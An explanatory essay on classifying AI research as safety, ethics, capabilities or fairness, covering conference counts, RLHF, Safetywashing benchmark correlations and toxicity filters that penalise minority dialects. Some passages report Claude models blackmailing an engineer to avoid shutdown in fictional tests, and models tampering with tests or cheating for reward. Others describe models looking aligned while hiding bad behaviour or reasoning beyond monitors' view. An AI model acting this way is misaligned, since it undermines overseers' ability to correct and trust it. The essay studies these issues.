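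The two conference counts of frontier safety agree closely. The team found shares of 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 6.1% in 2025 at its three conferences, and Silva found 1.5%, 4.0% and 6.4% at ten. This is good evidence that the rise doesn't depend on one set of conferences. It's weaker evidence that the classification is right, because both studies used DeepSeek models, gave them nearly the same four classes and covered many of the same papers, so their counts could easily contain the same mistakes.

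Using keywords, Stanford HAI counted 641 papers on security and safety at six conferences in 2025, but the team found 744 on frontier safety at just three of those six. A broader category at more conferences should contain more papers, so the keyword list probably misses papers that describe their subject in other words. If so, there's reason to doubt the institute's finding that responsible AI has stayed at around 8% of papers at general conferences since 2019, because the missing papers may account for most of the growth.

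### The same 4,317 papers, sorted twice

These counts all differ in their conferences, years and methods, so it's hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Silva's appendix avoids this problem by comparing only papers that Roytburg and Miller had also classified. Silva found 4,317 of them by matching titles.

In the table below, the rows are Roytburg and Miller's labels and the columns are Silva's classes. The comparison has no "mixed" label, but lists explainability separately. The paper counts are calculated from rounded percentages, so they may be off by one or two.

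| Label | Ethics | Frontier safety | Reliability | General machine learning | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 1,696 | 98 | 94 | 201 | 2,091 |
| Safety | 181 | 514 | 583 | 604 | 1,882 |
| Explainability | 63 | 66 | 153 | 62 | 344 |
| All | 1,940 | 678 | 830 | 867 | 4,317 |

The two studies mostly agree about which papers count as ethics, but not about which count as safety. Silva labels 81.1% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers the same way they do, compared with only 27.3% of their safety papers.

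The choice of categories is enough to reverse the result, even for the same papers from the same conferences. Roytburg and Miller treat explainability as part of safety, which gives 2,226 safety papers and 2,091 ethics papers, a 6% lead for safety. Silva's classes give 678 safety papers and 1,940 ethics papers, a lead of almost three to one for ethics.

About 740 of the 2,226 papers moved from safety to reliability because Silva limits safety to highly capable systems, while Roytburg and Miller's definition includes the robustness of any AI system. Silva suggests that readers who prefer the broader definition add the reliability class to safety. Safety then has 1,508 papers, still fewer than the 1,940 in ethics.

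The remaining gap comes largely from papers that Silva puts under general machine learning. These include 666 papers that Roytburg and Miller call safety or explainability, and 201 that they call ethics. Silva's explanation is that such papers use safety vocabulary in another sense. In "conservative" reinforcement learning, for example, the caution concerns estimates made from limited data and need not relate to preventing harm.

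I find this explanation plausible but incomplete. Roytburg and Miller used a language model to remove papers that only sounded like safety research, and found in their own checks that it agreed well with human readers. Silva instructed the other model to keep a paper under safety or ethics when in doubt. Either one of the two models misclassified many of these papers, or the models applied very different standards for a paper's "main topic". Silva does not report any human reading of the disputed papers that could settle this.

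The disagreement also depends on where a paper appeared. Silva kept 96.6% of the matched FAccT papers in either safety or ethics, and 95.3% of those from AIES, but only 37.3% of those from NeurIPS. Changing the definition would therefore barely affect a count restricted to ethics conferences, but it determines the result at general machine-learning conferences, where most of the safety papers are.

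The figures of 678 and 1,940 cover only papers that Roytburg and Miller's filter selected, so they aren't Silva's estimate of the two fields. The filter missed any safety paper that contained none of its keywords. Silva also screened all ten conferences and found 3,172 possible safety papers and 5,202 possible ethics papers, or 1.6 ethics papers for every safety paper instead of 2.9. Part of that difference comes from the 2025 NeurIPS and ICML papers, which only Silva had.

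The comparison also uses the classes from Silva's first pass, which still included papers that deal with safety or ethics only in passing. Over the whole collection, the second pass removed 31% of the safety candidates and 19% of the ethics candidates. At those rates, the matched set would shrink to roughly 470 safety papers and 1,580 ethics papers, making safety even smaller relative to ethics.

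### Research that the counts miss

The conference counts all leave out journals and any preprint that never appeared at one of their conferences. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints partly because authors often post a paper online and later publish it at a conference, so it would be counted twice. ETO includes preprints and journal articles, and matches titles, abstracts, references and other details to identify duplicates. It leaves out articles without an English title or abstract, which particularly affects the figures for China.

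Readers can also easily overlook which parts of a conference a study includes. Silva left out workshops and the special tracks for datasets and benchmarks. A new test for racial bias or deception might well appear in one of those tracks, and the study would then not count it toward either field.

Silva describes AI safety as a community that developed mainly outside universities, and none of these counts includes posts on its research forums, which suggests that the conference figures understate safety research. They probably understate AI ethics research too, because it draws on the social sciences and humanities, where journals and books matter more than conferences. I don't know which field they undercount more.

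Unpublished company research is missing from every count. ETO acknowledges that commercial and military research may never be written up, and that there is no way to know how much exists. Even published company research can be hard to find. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a large open database of scholarly work, and had to collect them from the company's website. ETO also uses OpenAlex, but its other sources may fill part of the gap.

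Strauss and colleagues studied generative AI research from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178 of 9,439 papers, or 12.5%, as safety and reliability research. That is about four times ETO's share, again with a much narrower denominator. The separate totals for companies and universities appear to leave out the safety papers. With those papers added back, the share was 15.1% for the companies (383 of 2,540 papers) and 11.5% for the universities (795 of 6,899).

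Unpublished company research could change the comparison between alignment and fairness. Strauss and colleagues found that company papers increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, and that only academics were still giving attention to ethics and bias. If unpublished research has the same balance, including it would add more to alignment than to fairness. But Strauss and colleagues also point out that companies have commercial reasons not to publish what they learn about harm from their products. A company that finds racial bias in its chatbot may fix the problem without telling anyone, so its published papers may be a poor guide to what its staff work on.

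## Classifying reinforcement learning from human feedback

Published papers can also be hard to classify, and those on RLHF are harder than most because a single paper could reasonably be counted as alignment, capabilities and bias research.

### How the training works

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, which isn't the same as doing what a user wants. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgement, and the training had three steps:

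1. Contractors wrote good replies to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's replies to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. The team used the rankings to train a separate network, the reward model, which gives any reply a score.
3. The language model wrote replies to about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model towards replies with higher scores.

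A ranking of four replies contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. For each pair, the reward model has the loss

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the reply the contractor preferred, y₂ is the other reply, and r is the score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the scores into a probability that a person would prefer y₁. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs.

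Suppose a user asks for a joke about a neighbouring country. Reply A is a pun on the country's name, reply B relies on an insulting stereotype, and the contractor prefers A. Early in training, the reward model might score A at 0.4 and B at 0.9. The difference is −0.5, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 0.38 and the loss is 0.97. If training moves A's score to 1.5 and B's to 0.5, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31.

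In the last step, the algorithm tries to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π is the probability that the language model now gives reply y, π₀ is the probability before this step began, and β sets the cost of drifting away from the starting point. The reward model only approximates what people prefer. Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards strange replies that get high scores but that nobody would like.

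In the example, suppose the language model starts by giving A 20% of the time and B 80%, with β = 1. If it doesn't change, its average is 0.70. If it always gives A, it gets the higher reward of 1.5 minus a penalty of log 5, or 1.61, for an average of −0.11. Its highest possible average is 0.80, which it reaches by giving A about 40% of the time. With β = 0.5, the penalty for any given change is halved, and the best share of A rises to about 65%. InstructGPT's objective also had a term that rewarded the model for predicting ordinary text well, because RLHF alone had made it worse at several standard language tests.

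These formulas don't refer to safety, prejudice or usefulness. The calculation would be the same if A and B were two spreadsheet formulas. One critic of RLHF points out that people could use it to train a spam filter, or to train a spambot by rating how human its messages sound. A coder therefore can't classify a paper from the algorithm alone and has to look at what the raters judged, what the researchers wanted and what they measured.

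### Why its developers called it alignment

InstructGPT came from OpenAI's alignment team. Ouyang and colleagues call the usual training objective "misaligned" because predicting web text differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They also wanted methods that would work for future systems. On tasks such as summarising, where a reply should contain only facts from the supplied text, InstructGPT's output included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

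Paul Christiano, one of their co-authors, explained in early 2023 why he had worked on RLHF at OpenAI since 2017. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align a powerful AI system is to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it towards the actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly. But before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had no interest in those problems. He wanted a working version so that people would start on them.

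More ambitious proposals need the same parts. One such proposal is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge. Christiano adds that researchers who have built real systems are better at telling which plans are too complicated to work.

He doesn't think all progress on RLHF is progress on alignment, though. A project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. His examples include training models to answer correctly where people can't easily check the answer, and fixing cases where a model seems to have information that it doesn't give its users. A project that makes a chatbot's replies a little more pleasant would need a better argument than that it uses RLHF.

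Some alignment researchers think RLHF does harm by hiding problems. It trains away the bad behaviour that raters recognise but can leave the bad behaviour they miss, so a model can look aligned when it isn't. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with weak raters whose mistakes stronger raters can catch, and that such experiments are a good way to produce realistic failures for study. That is a reasonable defence of the research, but it's less reassuring about companies and customers, who may assume that a polite chatbot is safe.

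It also matters whose intentions the model learns. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned InstructGPT to a particular group: contractors who mostly spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, the researchers who wrote their instructions, and the customers who supplied the prompts. Even the contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. During training, the team prioritized helpfulness to the user, even when a request was potentially harmful, and it prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. InstructGPT therefore usually did as the user asked even if that could cause harm. This is alignment in the sense of doing what users intend, but it's a weak example of safety research.

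### Why it also counts as capabilities research

Ouyang and colleagues supply much of the evidence for this label themselves. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's replies to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. The RLHF run for the largest model used less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. The team concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, spending more on this training was better value than building a bigger model.

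OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. When Christiano published his defence of RLHF, a critic replied that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. The critic attributed most of that effect to RLHF, which they considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

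Christiano disagreed about the cause. The public could easily try ChatGPT and talk to it directly, and it arrived when few people had noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He also thought people would soon have discovered what the models could do anyway, at the latest when GPT-4 was released, so he preferred to ask how much sooner investment came because of ChatGPT.

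Their positions were closer than they first seemed. The critic was comparing the $10 billion with total AI investment of $200–500 billion in 2023, an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. He guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed very powerful AI by one to four weeks. The critic guessed eight to sixteen, reasoning that the extra money would go more directly towards building such systems.

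None of these guesses isolates the effect of RLHF. The closest comparison was between OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which had supervised training, and its text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. Christiano had seen tests showing a real but modest difference, although the models may have differed in other ways. The critic pointed to Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as an example of what happens without RLHF. This relied on outsiders' guesses about how Microsoft had trained Sydney, and others in the discussion thought the company had done supervised training badly.

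The two agree that RLHF made language models more useful, and for classification this matters more than the dollar figure. It is enough to count much of the work as capabilities research, whether or not the work also helped alignment.

### What it did about toxicity and bias

Ouyang and colleagues chose contractors partly for their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and their ability to recognise harmful text. The contractors' instructions covered biased and toxic language, and they also recorded whether a reply denigrated a protected group. If instructions to raters were enough to classify a paper, InstructGPT would count as bias research.

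When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. Human raters and an automatic toxicity classifier agreed on both results. When told to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Training therefore seems more likely to have made InstructGPT better at following instructions of any kind than to have made it averse to toxic language.

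InstructGPT scored about the same as GPT-3 on the team's two tests of bias, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs. Both contain pairs of sentences that differ in a social characteristic such as gender. The team measured how strongly a model favoured one sentence over the other by calculating the entropy of the probabilities it gave them. A model that gives both sentences the same probability has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum, and counts as unbiased, while probabilities of 90% and 10% give 0.47 bits. Telling InstructGPT to be respectful made it look more biased on this measure.

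That last result is weaker evidence of stereotyping than it seems, because entropy is low whenever a model strongly prefers one sentence, even the one that contradicts the stereotype. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in the bias and thought the instruction might simply have made the model more certain. The tests do support the conclusion that toxicity can fall without any measurable reduction in stereotyping.

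Gender bias also hardly changed in Anthropic's April 2022 chatbot. In 2024, Ren and colleagues compared many chat models on CrowS-Pairs and found only a weak relation between bias scores and general ability, so making models more capable had not reliably fixed the problem. Neither study isolates the effect of RLHF on bias in today's models.

Some work on RLHF belongs to fairness research. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that, for text that disproportionately affects a minority group, developers might give more weight to raters from that group. A study of whether this weighting changes how a model treats the group would be fairness research, even though it uses RLHF.

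### Aims, and what companies would have done anyway

Sorting by the researchers' aim puts Christiano's early work and InstructGPT under alignment. But researchers can easily claim an aim. Ren and colleagues complain that people tend to accept work from safety teams or famous safety researchers as safety research by default, even when different authors and some reframing would make it an ordinary capabilities paper. Researchers who want grants from safety funders also have a reason to describe their work as safety research.

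A different test is whether a company would have done the work anyway. In 2017 the commercial case for RLHF was weak because most researchers thought the method impractical. By 2022 companies routinely trained models on human data to suit their own products, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge. A company that now tunes its chatbot for higher customer ratings would do so even if it had no interest in alignment.

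Christiano always expected somebody to develop RLHF eventually. Another critic concluded that his work had therefore made no difference. Christiano replied that doing something earlier, and in a different way, matters. The reply is fair, but it applies to harms as well as benefits. If an early start gave alignment researchers useful years to study the method's failures, it also gave companies a better product sooner.

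The test is more useful for judging whether work is neglected than for deciding which field it belongs to. Companies have commercial reasons to stop their chatbots from insulting customers. That work can still count as safety, but the commercial reasons suggest that it needs less outside support. Some people in the alignment community argue on these grounds for leaving ordinary RLHF to capabilities teams, except for projects that a company would probably skip, such as getting a reward model's error rate extremely low.

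### Whether safety improves by more than ability

The remaining test is whether RLHF improves safety by more than a general gain in ability would. *Safetywashing*, by Ren and colleagues, is the main attempt to measure this across many models. It summarizes general ability as a weighted sum of test scores, each rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. With only two positively correlated tests, both weights would be 0.71, so a model one standard deviation above average on both would score about 1.4. In the real data, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

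A positive figure in the table below means more capable models tended to be safer by that test, and a negative figure means they tended to be less safe.

| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that people prefer, as judged by a language model | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Replies that people prefer, by users' votes | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Knowledge of everyday morality | ETHICS | 82.2% |
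| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gender bias | Winogender | 75.6% |
| Unequal decisions about social groups | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting human-written attempts to bypass safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Ethical conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
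| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

The two preference tests come closest to measuring what RLHF trains for, and scores on both rise with ability. Ren and colleagues conclude that a company could raise its "alignment" scores just by building a larger model. They argue that people prefer competent replies, so aligning a model with people's preferences partly means making it more competent. Results on tests of moral conduct were very different from those on tests of moral knowledge. Bias scores were mostly unrelated to ability, except on Winogender.

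The safety figures are correlations with the summary of all 12 ability tests, so they should be compared with the ability tests' own correlations with that summary. Those must be about 84% (the square root of 0.71), because the summary captures about 71% of the variation in the tests. The 67.5% average correlation between ability tests, which Ren and colleagues note, is too low a standard and makes MT-Bench look as much like an ability test as the ability tests themselves. Measured against 84%, MT-Bench comes close to being an ability test, while Chatbot Arena clearly measures something else as well.

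The sample is also small, at 26 models, so the 33.2% correlation for Discrim-Eval could plausibly reflect a true correlation anywhere from roughly −6% to 64%. That range is too wide to show whether this kind of bias is nearly independent of ability.

A more serious problem for classifying RLHF is that every model in Ren and colleagues' main comparison had already been through some kind of chat training, so the results can't show how much that training helps. In the InstructGPT study, people preferred the outputs of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a model more than a hundred times its size, so the training clearly had a large effect separate from size. Ren and colleagues also tested models without chat training. Among these, MT-Bench scores still had a 64.2% correlation with ability, and some of the best models beat many chat models. Preference scores evidently depend on both ability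 and training.

The fairest test is to compare the same model before and after RLHF and measure its ability both times. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep making this comparison once a safety score becomes popular, because raising ability is an easy way to raise the score. A coder can still check whether a particular paper makes it. InstructGPT made up fewer facts than GPT-3 but did somewhat worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation, so its gain in truthfulness didn't come only from greater general ability. Toxicity improved only when the model was instructed to be respectful, and bias didn't improve.

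Some safety properties have continued to get worse as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This ability makes the model harder to monitor, because people can no longer rely on reading its reasoning to catch bad behaviour.

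### Automatic checks and written principles

Human preference was once the only important source of reward, but outcome-based reinforcement learning bases the reward on the result, such as whether a program passes its tests. The optimisation step can stay much the same, with an automatic check replacing the reward model's score. Most of this work is easy to classify as capabilities research because it aims to help models get more tasks right. But it has made alignment training harder, since models now act in situations that the older human feedback never covered.

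*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a failure at Anthropic. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The vast majority of their alignment training had been ordinary RLHF on chats, with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own. This training had been enough while people mainly used the models for conversation. Kutasov and colleagues think the models fell back on what they had learned from their original training text, which includes many stories about badly behaved AI.

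Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Selecting the examples with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even less well, probably because that model was bad at identifying good behaviour in such situations. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

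A quite different set of training examples had a *user* face an ethical dilemma and the AI give advice in line with Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should think and behave. Training on three million tokens of this advice (a token is a word or part of one) matched the best result from a set of dilemmas 28 times as large, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The written principles seem to have been essential, since the rate was 19% without the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution.

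In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different specifications of how they should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could still end up with different values. A coder who looks only at the final training data may therefore miss what shaped a model's behaviour.

These results are encouraging but inconclusive about how far alignment training can carry over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training was itself aimed at harmlessness. They have also used the methods on every production Claude model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, which is better evidence, though they changed other parts of the training too. They don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. In separate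 work on having AI agents carry out alignment training, Anthropic didn't test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Lindsey is more pessimistic, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on near-copies of a test could nearly eliminate the bad behaviour on that test without improving behaviour much elsewhere. A good score on situations close to the training data is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better aligned in general.

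### A rule for coders

A usable rule has to rely on what a coder can find in a paper. Neither aims nor counterfactuals meet that standard very well, so it's better to classify by what the researchers set out to measure:

1. Mark every paper on RLHF, or on similar ways of training behaviour into a model, as "alignment training". This records the method and leaves the field open, so that other people can reclassify the whole group and see how the totals change.
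2. Assign the paper to a field by its main results. It is alignment research if they concern a specific way in which models depart from what developers or users intend, such as deception or making up facts, and measure it separately from overall quality. It is capabilities research if they are overall preference ratings, task scores, speed or cost. It is fairness research if they concern differences between social groups, either in how the model treats them or in whose preferences it learns.
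3. If the main results belong to two fields, count half a paper in each.
4. Also mark alignment papers as frontier safety if the failure could contribute to a catastrophe in a highly capable system.
5. Ignore whether the method worked. A failed attempt to reduce bias is still fairness research.

Under this rule, InstructGPT counts as half alignment and half capabilities, because its main results include both truthfulness and overall preference. It doesn't count as fairness, since the bias tests were a small part of the evaluation. A faster algorithm for RLHF is capabilities research even if an alignment team wrote it. *Teaching Claude Why* counts as both alignment and frontier safety. The study of raters from minority groups would count as fairness, and as half alignment if it also measured how well the model followed their intentions.

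The rule works poorly for early RLHF papers. Researchers first developed RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, so a coder who looks at the main results would probably see task scores and classify the work as capabilities research. But Christiano did the work for alignment reasons, and later alignment research depended on it. It would be best to flag such papers as disputed and report the totals under both classifications.

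Repairs to training environments are also hard to classify. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is strengthening its reinforcement learning environments and pre-training data to improve alignment. If engineers prevent a coding model from tampering with its tests to pass them, they remove a reward for cheating and probably also make the model better at programming. Unless they measure the two effects separately, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the work to count as alignment and how much as capabilities.

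## Classifying toxicity filters and other content safeguards

Besides RLHF, developers use toxicity filters to make language models less abusive. These filters are classifiers that score text for abusive or hateful content and block or remove whatever exceeds a threshold. They are hard to assign to one category because the same filter can protect people from abuse and unfairly silence some of them.

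### How a filter works

To build a toxicity filter, developers collect comments, have people mark the abusive ones, and train a model to predict those marks for new text. Google's Jigsaw unit trained its widely used classifier, Perspective API, on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it is likely to make people leave a discussion.

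The classifier gives each text a score between 0 and 1. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that Perspective's score is a probability, so a comment that scores 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but not necessarily more severely toxic.

Whoever uses the classifier chooses the threshold and what happens to content that scores above it. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, mentions deletion, age barriers, warning labels and review by a human moderator as possible responses. Jigsaw itself advises against leaving the decision entirely to software.

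Developers of language models can remove toxic documents from the training data, so that the model never learns from them, or discard a finished model's replies that score too high for toxicity. Many also check users' requests.

Suppose a website receives 1,000 posts in standard English and 1,000 in a minority dialect, and 100 in each group are abusive. The people who labelled the toxicity filter's training examples didn't know the dialect well and marked some of its ordinary expressions as rude. The filter therefore tends to give harmless posts in the dialect higher scores.

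| Threshold | Abusive posts blocked, standard English | Abusive posts blocked, dialect | Harmless posts blocked, standard English | Harmless posts blocked, dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 (5%) | 135 of 900 (15%) |
| 0.7 | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 18 of 900 (2%) | 54 of 900 (6%) |

With a threshold of 0.5, the filter reduces the number of abusive posts that readers see from 200 to 40, but dialect speakers are three times as likely as other users to have a harmless post blocked. Someone who measures abuse will therefore correctly report a success, while someone who compares the dialects will correctly report discrimination.

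Raising the threshold to 0.7 narrows the gap in wrongful blocks from 10 percentage points to 4, but it lets through 40 more abusive posts, and dialect speakers are still three times as likely to have a harmless post blocked. Using a higher threshold only for posts in the dialect could equalise the wrongful blocks, but its speakers would then get less protection from abuse in their own dialect.

Ghimire (2025) found in *How AI Fails* that an open toxicity model scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. Ghimire blames the seemingly neutral threshold for turning biased scores into discrimination. That is partly right, since the threshold determines how many people the bias affects, but changing the threshold doesn't correct the scores.

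Maarten Sap and colleagues documented the labelling problem in the example in 2019, when they found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to two times more likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive than other tweets. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), who review this research in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, add that human labellers marked fewer such tweets as offensive when they knew the likely dialect.

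Another cause is the choice of training examples. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) explain that much online abuse targets minorities, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" appear often in the abusive examples. A classifier can then learn to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse.

### What filtering did to early language models

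Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard test of toxic output in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took the openings of 100,000 sentences from web pages and had language models write 25 continuations of each. A model failed on an opening if Perspective, the toxicity classifier, gave at least one continuation a score of 0.5 or more. GPT-3 failed on 87% of the toxic openings and 50% of the others. It could have reached 50% even if fewer than 3% of its continuations were toxic, because it had 25 attempts at each opening.

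Gehman and colleagues then tried to make the older GPT-2 less toxic. The model initially failed on 48% of the non-toxic openings. Banning a list of swearwords and slurs reduced this only to 43%, while further training on non-toxic text reduced it to 23%. Steering the model away from toxicity as it wrote gave the lowest rate, 17%, but this method was tested with only 10 attempts per opening, so it had fewer chances to fail.

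Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, tested filters on both a model's training data and its output. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a large collection of web pages, then trained others after removing every document above a chosen toxicity score. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents. Training on these reduced failures on non-toxic openings from 44% to 17%, while filtering the original model's output reduced them to 5%. Using both methods reduced them to 1%. Human raters agreed that the methods had made the models less toxic.

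The model trained with the strictest filter predicted ordinary web text only about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. The filter worsened predictions more for text about female actors than male actors, and more for tweets in African American English than in white-aligned English.

The remaining "toxic" outputs were often false alarms. After the strongest interventions, human raters judged most outputs with a Perspective score above 0.75 to be harmless. With the strictest training filter, 30% of outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". The classifier also gave higher toxicity scores to outputs after prompts in African American English than after other prompts, but human raters found similar levels of toxicity. They rated only 100 outputs for each combination of model and dialect, too few to rule out a modest difference.

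Xu and colleagues found the same kind of harm with GPT-2. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. The steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. A different detoxification method, at a strong setting, raised that ratio to almost 400. Crowdworkers also rated the detoxified models' continuations lower in quality after prompts in African American English than after prompts in white-aligned English.

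Measures of prediction can also miss bias altogether. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts at least a share ε of a model's texts, the loss per token (a measure of prediction error) on a text of n tokens can rise by at most

−ln(ε) / n

For texts of 100 tokens and a filter that accepts only 1% of them, the limit is 0.046, whereas the strictest training filter added 0.17 even on the least toxic documents. An output filter could therefore reject every text about female actors and still look almost harmless on this measure.

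### Current safeguards

Recent studies still find uneven errors, but filters differ in which errors they make. *Lost in Moderation* tested services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw in 2024 with more than five million queries. On one set of online comments, Google's service wrongly flagged 58% of the harmless ones and Amazon's flagged 7.5%. The services tended to over-flag speech about Black and LGBTQIA+ people, and they often missed hateful statements about disabled people. In a set of 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

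Another audit seems to contradict this. In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) tested four services, including Google's and OpenAI's, and found Google's the fairest and OpenAI's the least fair. One of their measures was demographic parity, meaning that a classifier flags similar shares of comments about different groups. A classifier that flags almost everything scores well on this measure. So does one that flags at random, which is why Achara and Chhabra use a random classifier as their standard of fairness. In the other audit, Google's service flagged more harmless text than any other service on all four datasets, so it could treat groups similarly and still be a bad filter.

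Newer systems include guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a request to a chatbot is harmful. Sabadin and colleagues tested three of them in eleven languages on hateful statements without slurs and on harmless statements that resemble hate, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it. The seven-billion-parameter PolyGuard missed less than 1% of the hateful statements in English but 16% in Arabic and 40% in Hindi written in Latin script. It also flagged 57% to 69% of the harmless statements, depending on the language.

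Making a guard model larger helped much more in some languages than in others. Sabadin and colleagues measured how often a model gave a random hateful statement a higher score than a random harmless one, where 50% is chance. Across nine languages, the average was 65% for a small version of Qwen3Guard and 81% for a larger one. The rate rose only from 55% to 59% in Arabic and stayed at 54% in Hindi.

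The absolute error rates probably overstate how often the guard models err in ordinary use, since the test used deliberately difficult statements and the models were built to judge chatbot requests. Two of the three researchers also work for a company that builds moderation systems. The differences between languages are more convincing, and other work supports them. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that specialised guard models did worse than general-purpose language models in African languages, either refusing harmless requests or missing harmful ones.

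Filters on image generators can also make more errors in some dialects than in others. For *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had a language model rewrite image prompts in five dialects of English. One open filter scored a request for a photograph of an unmade bed at 0.07 for toxicity in standard English and 0.69 in African American English. It flagged 16% of harmless prompts in standard English, 32% in African American English and 44% in Chicano English, but only 8% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's filter almost never flagged harmless prompts in any dialect, but it missed slightly more of the harmful ones in most dialects than in standard English.

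Kim and colleagues also found that a filter trained only on standard English wrongly flagged harmless dialect prompts at rates that differed from the rate for standard English prompts by an average of 11 percentage points. Training on equal amounts of all six varieties removed the gap, and including even 1% dialect text nearly removed it. I doubt the problem is this easy to fix in practice. The harmless prompts came from photo captions and the harmful ones from a collection of risky requests, so the two were easy to tell apart. The same language model also wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing.

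Filters on training data still remove minority dialects disproportionately. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality and found that most were more likely to keep white mainstream English than African American Language. In its counts for a common training collection, a list of banned words removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that a classifier had identified as African American Language. Some of the removals may be justified, because the remaining texts include stereotypes and many aren't natural examples of the dialect.

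The problem also occurs in RLHF. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models agreed less with human preferences on African American Language than on white mainstream English, and often scored white mainstream English higher.

### Filters for weapons and cyberattacks

Developers use similar classifiers to screen for help with weapons or cyberattacks. They replace the examples of abuse with examples of dangerous requests, but the score and threshold work the same way. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe researchers filtering training data to remove both hateful passages and dangerous information that also has peaceful uses. A guard model with a broad safety policy can screen for hate speech and weapons-related content at once.

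Researchers and companies treat filters for content about weapons or cyberattacks as frontier safety, because the possible harm is catastrophic. The category therefore depends on the harm that the researchers are trying to prevent or measure, not on the technique.

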